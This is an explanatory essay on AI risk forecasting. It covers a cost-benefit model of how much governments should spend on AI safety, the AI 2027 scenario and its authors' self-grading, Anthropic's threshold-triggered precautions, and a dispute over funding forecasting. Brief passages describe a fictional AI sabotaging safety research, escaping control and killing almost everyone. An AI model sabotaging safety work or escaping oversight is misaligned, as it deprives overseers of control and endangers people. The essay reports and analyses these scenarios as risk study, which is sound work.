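In 1996, Harry Slaper and colleagues estimated that without any limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, skin cancer would become up to four times as common by 2100. Under the 1987 limits it would become up to twice as common, and under the 1992 limits the increase would peak at almost 10% around 2060. On these figures, the 1987 limits removed about two-thirds of the increase expected by 2100, and the later agreements removed nearly all of the rest. Governments adopted the 1987 limits mainly because of forecasts, and the later ones after scientists had measured the damage and traced it to chlorine.

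## AI forecasts and spending on safety

When governments negotiated limits on CFCs, they could compare the cost of the limits with the damage they expected without them. People deciding how much to spend on AI safety have many forecasts of how dangerous AI is and how soon the harm will come, but very little evidence about how much their money would help.

### From a probability to a budget

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) treats AI safety like other public spending that saves lives. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual GDP per person. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP when faced with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

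In the model, a country spends a share x of its income on reducing the risk of extinction for several years, after which the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. The risk that remains is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−ax).

Here δ₀ is the default risk, φ is the share of it that unlimited spending would remove, and *a* measures how quickly that share is removed as spending rises. The formula is a conditional forecast that gives a probability for each possible budget. To set *a*, Jones asks what fraction of the removable risk would be eliminated by spending a whole year's GDP.

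| Input | Baseline | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Default risk of extinction | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that spending could ever remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

The best budget is the one at which spending slightly more would cost people exactly as much as it saved them. This happens when

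e^(ax) = a × φδ₀ × V × (1 − x)².

V is the value of an average American's remaining life when the danger arrives, about 122 times a year's consumption. The last factor accounts for each further sacrifice hurting more when people have already given up a lot. With the baseline inputs, a is 6.93 and the two sides are equal when x is 15.8%. Spending 15.8% of a country's GDP on safety every year for ten years would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

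The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Best annual budget (share of GDP) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Default risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Default risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
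| People also value a future generation as large as the present one | 29.5% |

The budget is lower at 80% effectiveness than at 50% because a country with very effective safety measures can remove most of the removable risk for less money.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from the ranges above. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the other third. According to Gilson (2026), 1% of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, and Jones thinks the right figure is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, also conclude that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. Their argument uses ordinary cost–benefit analysis and doesn't rely on the interests of people in the distant future.

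The simulations don't add any evidence about AI, because Jones chose the ranges. When he let the default risk go as high as 10% instead of 2%, the average budget rose from 8.1% to 20.7%. People who doubt that anyone can estimate such risks could fairly say that the resulting budget is also a guess, but the model does show which guesses affect the budget most.

### Whether the risk or the remedy matters more

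The formula for the best budget multiplies the default risk by the share of it that spending can remove, and uses neither number anywhere else. Halving either one therefore lowers the budget from 15.8% to 8.3%.

People have studied the size of the existential risk from AI much more than how much of it money could remove. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. He has no similar survey for the share that money could remove, so he allows anything from none to all of it.

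The effectiveness of spending also determines whether a given risk justifies any budget. The next table shows the default risk below which the best budget is zero, calculated from Jones's formula with the other inputs at their baseline values.

| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove | Spend nothing if the default risk is below |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.24% |
| 20% | 0.73% |
| 10% | 1.6% |
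| 5% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 16% |

In the persuasion tournament, the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38% and the median AI specialist put it at 3%. These estimates run to 2100 and already allow for people's responses, whereas the model uses ten-year default risks, so they serve here only as an illustration. If spending a year's GDP on safety removed 50% of the removable risk, the superforecasters' estimate would justify spending about 5% of GDP and the specialists' about 27%. If it removed only 5%, neither estimate would justify spending anything. The two groups would disagree about whether to spend at all only if it removed between about 5% and 35%. Better evidence about the effectiveness of safety spending could therefore settle whether to spend anything, even if the groups never agreed about the risk.

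The formula assumes that spending has a single starting rate of effectiveness, which then gradually declines. In reality, a few cheap projects may be far more effective than the average, so they could be worth funding even if the formula gives a budget of zero for a national programme.

Safety spending can be worthwhile even if it might not work. Suppose it is equally likely to be as effective as in the baseline or useless. On average, it can then remove half as much risk, so the best budget is 8.3% of GDP.

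Officials also have to base the budget on the default risk, rather than on a forecast that already accounts for their spending. Suppose the default risk is 1%, and a forecaster who expects the government to spend 15.8% of GDP correctly announces an overall risk of 0.67%. If officials mistook that figure for the default risk, the model would give them a budget of only 11.5% of GDP, so the forecast would reduce the spending it assumed.

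Even if the model's inputs are right, governments may not spend what it recommends. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) compares Jones's figures with American spending on asteroid defence, which she puts at $3 billion, a generous estimate. By her rough estimate, this spending reduced the ten-year chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population by 0.0012 percentage points. That works out to about $0.75 million per expected life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life ten years from now.

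Americans may care less about extinction than the combined value of individual lives suggests, or they may find it hard to judge spending on very unlikely events. Countries can also leave the expense to others, since deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. Chevalier thinks these problems could be worse for AI. Voters can't easily tell whether officials are spending enough when the probability is subjective, and a country that invests in safety may fall behind others.

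### A scenario that its authors hope is wrong

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by a new nonprofit called the AI Futures Project, presents its forecast as a story. A fictional American company's AI systems automate programming in early 2027 and then improve themselves until, about a year later, they are much better than the best humans at every mental task. Researchers notice signs that the systems are sabotaging safety work, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the company continues at full speed and the AI kills almost everyone in 2030, while in the other, the company slows down for a few months and people keep control.

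In Filan's *50* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, co-author Eli Lifland says that people often talked about an AI takeover without working out how it would happen. He and his co-authors wanted to give critics something specific to disagree with and help people who agreed decide what to work on. They also thought a story would make the danger feel more real to a wide audience than an abstract argument would.

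*AI 2027* says in a footnote, quoted in *se gyges response to ai 2027*, that "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass". Reboot's *the future is constructed not predicted* criticizes it for burying this hope in a footnote while making the scenario seem inevitable, and argues that it should have shown readers where people could still change the outcome. The scenario's second ending partly answers this criticism by showing one vote leading to a different future. But Lifland says that people in that ending "barely got by", and that he and his coauthors had trouble writing a realistic version in which people had enough time to be confident.

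The scenario reached many more people than its authors expected. Lifland puts the response at about the 90th percentile of his expectations, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) credits it with making the team famous worldwide. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* says the team has also run more than 30 rounds of a four-hour exercise in which people play out the arrival of advanced AI. Participants have included congressional staffers, journalists, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

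#### The authors' own grades

AI 2027 gives numbers and dates for many of its predictions, so people who judge forecasts by accuracy can test parts of it. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the earliest predictions with what happened.

| Prediction | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified (programming problems), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
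| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its American rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The AI Futures Project concluded that progress on the quantitative measures was roughly 65% as fast as predicted, and that most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. In August 2026 it raised the 65% estimate to 70–90%. It also acknowledged that its scenario was wrong to predict that China's government would consolidate the country's AI projects by the middle of the year, which apparently had not happened.

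Forecasters rarely publish grades like these, but the result depends on choices they made after the events. They got the 65% figure by averaging within categories first. The mean of the 15 individual predictions would have been 75% and the median 84%, but seven of the 15 concerned computing power, and the forecasters didn't want to give that topic so much weight. Their original graph of how long a programming task AI could complete also contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the pace on the faulty graph and 104% of the pace in a central version of the model behind it. The forecasters could have settled such questions in advance by publishing a grading plan with the scenario.

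The scenario as a whole is almost certain to be wrong. If a story has ten independent details that are each 80% likely, the chance that all of them come true is 11%. Lifland says the authors tried to get the most important points right and knew that many of the details were unlikely. Readers can therefore learn more from the pace of progress than from judging whether the whole story is right.

#### Changing dates

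When AI 2027 appeared, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median date of 2028 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the team defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. The title refers to what the team saw as one of the most likely years, not to the median, and many readers missed the distinction. One of the most likely years can come before the median if the forecast also gives some weight to much later dates.

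Kokotajlo later pushed his median for AGI back to 2030, with full automation of programming in late 2029. Then, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for automated programming moved earlier, to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. In August both moved slightly earlier again. By then the project was extrapolating the date in three ways, from the length of tasks AI can do, how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue, and all three gave similar results.

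Changes in the median don't always matter for decisions. When Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2030, he still gave about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, according to Lifland. An organisation that should prepare for any risk above 10% would still have had reason to prepare by 2027, but one with a threshold of 30% would not.

The August update also clarified what the forecasts meant. The supplementary material had implied that they allowed for government intervention and other causes of delay, but some authors had explicitly assumed no such delays. The forecasts now estimate when each milestone would arrive if development went as fast as technically feasible. This is more useful to a government considering a slowdown, especially as the revised model can also estimate the effect of limiting the computing power available for AI development. But if governments do slow AI down, nobody will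 be able to check the forecasts directly.

#### Whether it changed a decision

Fame doesn't show that a forecast was useful. Lifland believes that many people have entered AI safety because of the scenario AI 2027. That would be a real effect, since choosing a career is a major decision. Measuring it requires knowing what those people would have done otherwise. A reader who would have taken a job in AI safety anyway, or who left equally useful work to take one, adds little or nothing to the scenario's value.

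A document from before the decision would be strong evidence, such as a draft budget that an official changed after reading the scenario, with the reason written down at the time. The exercises could provide even better evidence. If more congressional offices asked for a session than the team could serve, the team could choose among them by lottery and later compare what the offices with and without a session did about AI.

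It would be harder to show that AI 2027 was a self-defeating forecast. Progress in 2025 ran at 65% of the predicted pace, but this isn't enough evidence, because the figure reflected results such as lower programming scores and there is no sign that any company slowed down because of the scenario. If a company found its AI sabotaging safety research and its leaders voted to pause, citing AI 2027 in their minutes, that would be strong evidence that the scenario had changed their decision. To conclude that it had prevented a catastrophe, we would also need good reason to think that the AI would have escaped control without the pause.

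A forecast can also bring about what it predicts. If executives read about a race with China and decided to go faster, events would follow the scenario more closely, and the authors would score better for accuracy. Anyone assessing the scenario's influence should therefore look for decisions to speed up as well as to slow down. The authors' next scenario, AI 2040: Plan A, which they released in July 2026, describes what they think governments should do. Separating their recommendations from their predictions makes both easier to judge.

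### A safeguard triggered by a forecast

AI companies also make forecasts that affect their own precautions. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met a threshold in its safety policy for progress accelerated by AI. The threshold applies if the company observes or expects such an acceleration. Anthropic made the statement in an amendment to its S-1, the form American companies file before selling shares to the public. According to the filing, it relied on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed from current models.

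Acting on an expectation makes sense when precautions take time to prepare. If being caught unprepared would cost Anthropic five times as much as preparing early, then under the cost–loss rule it should prepare whenever the chance that AI progress will accelerate is above 20%. If progress then didn't accelerate, that alone wouldn't show that Anthropic was wrong to prepare.

People can score the forecast itself only if the company has defined it precisely enough. "Expect" could mean a probability of 55% or 95%, so a fair test would need a stated probability, a deadline and an agreed way to measure the acceleration. Outsiders can help make a forecast testable. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates an earlier Anthropic prediction about powerful AI precisely enough for events to prove it true or false, and puts the chance of it coming true at around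 6%. It also calls it unfortunate that Anthropic didn't make intermediate predictions that people could have checked sooner.

The kind of precaution also affects whether observers can check the forecast. If Anthropic protects its models better against theft, its research can continue at the same speed, and observers can still see whether it accelerates, just as people in the riverside town can watch the water rise behind the barriers. If the company slows its research instead, the acceleration may never happen, and the forecast may look wrong because the company acted on it.

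In either case, later observers could check when Anthropic introduced each precaution and whether it followed its policy. They couldn't observe the harm that would have occurred without the precautions. They also couldn't tell whether the forecast had made any difference unless they knew what Anthropic would have done if the threshold hadn't been met.

Anthropic's interests could bias such a forecast in either direction. Investors may like to hear that progress is about to speed up, but stricter precautions cost money. An independent estimate of the same probability would help outsiders judge whether either motive had affected the announcement.

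### The dispute over funding

In 2026, people who had worked on forecasting for years argued publicly about whether it had been worth its funding. A trader who had once ranked first on the prediction site Manifold said that donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways to do good, had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting without tangible gains. The trader contrasted this with spending on other causes, which had freed hens from cages and prevented malaria deaths with mosquito nets. The trader also thought that if forecasts were useful, donors would pay teams to answer important questions, but most of the money had gone to platforms and tools. The trader thought people kept paying because they enjoyed forecasting and it had become part of the movement's culture.

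Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which has received tens of millions of dollars in grants, shared some of these concerns and said the impact was still far from what he had hoped. But he argued that the research had affected important decisions. His clearest public example is a grant programme for better AI benchmarks at Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. The persuasion tournament partly inspired the programme, because its participants expected AI to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years. The tournament also showed that progress on those benchmarks would do little to settle disagreements about AI's effects.

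In this example, inaccurate forecasts were still useful. The tournament's forecasters had badly underestimated how fast AI would improve on several benchmarks, but the funder only needed to know that the existing tests would soon be too easy, and the forecasts were good enough for that. Their value is less clear, because they were only one influence on the programme. It depends on whether the funder would have started the programme without them and on how much the new benchmarks have helped.

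Much of Rosenberg's other evidence is confidential. He says the institute has informed AI companies' policies on when more capable models need stronger safeguards, and has advised senior American national security officials. It shares the details with its funders, who then judge its impact. This may be enough for the funders, but other people can't check these claims.

One reader objected that superforecasters who underestimated the risk of extinction might have weakened the companies' policies. Rosenberg replied that the work had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists tend to agree. That agreement is only weakly reassuring, though, because most participants in the study of AI-assisted epidemics expected AI to match top virologists years later than it did.

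A researcher who runs a forecasting platform suggested valuing forecasts by how much spending they inform and how much more effective they make it. For example, $100 million of forecasting would pay for itself if it informed $10 billion of spending and made it 1% more effective. If the United States ever spent 1% of its GDP on AI safety, as Jones recommends, an improvement of about 0.03% in a single year would cover the same $100 million. The critic distrusts calculations that multiply a small percentage by a very large number, because people are bad at estimating small percentages. That is a reason to doubt any particular figure, but the calculation still shows that forecasting could be worth its cost without producing anything as visible as a mosquito net, so the lack of public successes doesn't prove that the money was wasted.

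#### Better questions

The executive director of the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, a former adviser at the British Treasury, criticized forecasters for spending weeks perfecting the wording of questions that senior officials never asked. According to the director, these officials often don't know which risks they should be looking at. Even if a forecast answers the right question, a minister's private office may send it back for being too technical.

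The director thinks the main benefit of numbers is that they make disagreement visible. Two officials who both call an event "likely" may discover that their estimates are 40 percentage points apart, and can then find out why. The director argues that, by comparison, decision-makers hardly care whether one forecaster is 2% more accurate than another.

The cost–loss rule supports much of this argument. Because the ministry's threshold is 12%, a disagreement between 11% and 13% affects its decision, but one between 50% and 90% doesn't. To tell whether a disagreement matters, officials need to know what they are deciding and at what probability they would change their minds.

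The Swift Centre runs workshops for officials, so its director has an interest in moving money from research to training. But Rosenberg, whose institute does the research, also says that forecasts of what each policy would achieve are often the most useful to decision-makers, and that matching these forecasts to their actual needs is still a big challenge.

### Writing the decision down first

Neither side of the funding dispute has a record of what decision-makers would have done without the forecasts. They could create one by writing down a few facts before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose a health agency is considering extra monitoring for AI agents that handle patients' records in 200 hospitals. Monitoring costs 2 units per hospital, a serious incident costs 20, and the agency expects monitoring to halve the risk. Monitoring is worth paying for if the risk without it is above 20%.

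| Entry | What the agency writes |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to pay for monitoring this year |
| Default plan | Don't pay, because staff put the risk of an incident at 10% per hospital |
| Threshold | Pay if the risk without monitoring is above 20% |
| Conditional forecasts | 30% without monitoring, 15% with it |
| Choice | Pay, starting with 100 hospitals chosen by lottery |

The agency should write down the default plan and the threshold before it sees the forecasts. Otherwise, staff may later wrongly remember that they always intended to pay, or adjust the threshold to fit a choice they have already made.

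Suppose the hospitals without monitoring have 30 incidents over the year and those with it have 15. Both conditional forecasts were then accurate. Monitoring prevented about 15 incidents, which would have cost 300 units, and the agency paid 200 units for it. Since the agency would otherwise have monitored no hospitals, the forecasts were worth about 100 units in the first year, minus what the agency paid for them. If the agency had already planned to start monitoring in the same 100 hospitals, the forecasts would have been just as accurate but worth nothing for this decision.

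A funder could keep the same kind of record for every grant. If forecasts changed 12 decisions out of 100, evaluators could focus on those 12 and compare the grants the funder made with the ones it had planned. They should count the changes that turned out badly as well as the successes.

For a single decision about an AI catastrophe, a lottery would not reveal what the other choice would have led to. The record would still show whether the forecast had changed the decision, but any estimate of the benefit would depend on the conditional forecasts. In the ministry's case, suppose the staff had estimated the default risk at 8% before hearing the forecast of 30%. Buying the safeguard saves 15 units on average if the forecast is right and wastes about 3.3 if the staff are right. The purchase was a good choice if the forecast was at least 18% likely to be the correct one of the two. People could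 then debate that probability instead of whether a year without a default had proved anyone right.

Even when decisions are confidential, a company or security agency could give a sealed, dated copy of each record to an independent auditor, who would publish only how many decisions the forecasts changed and how those decisions turned out.
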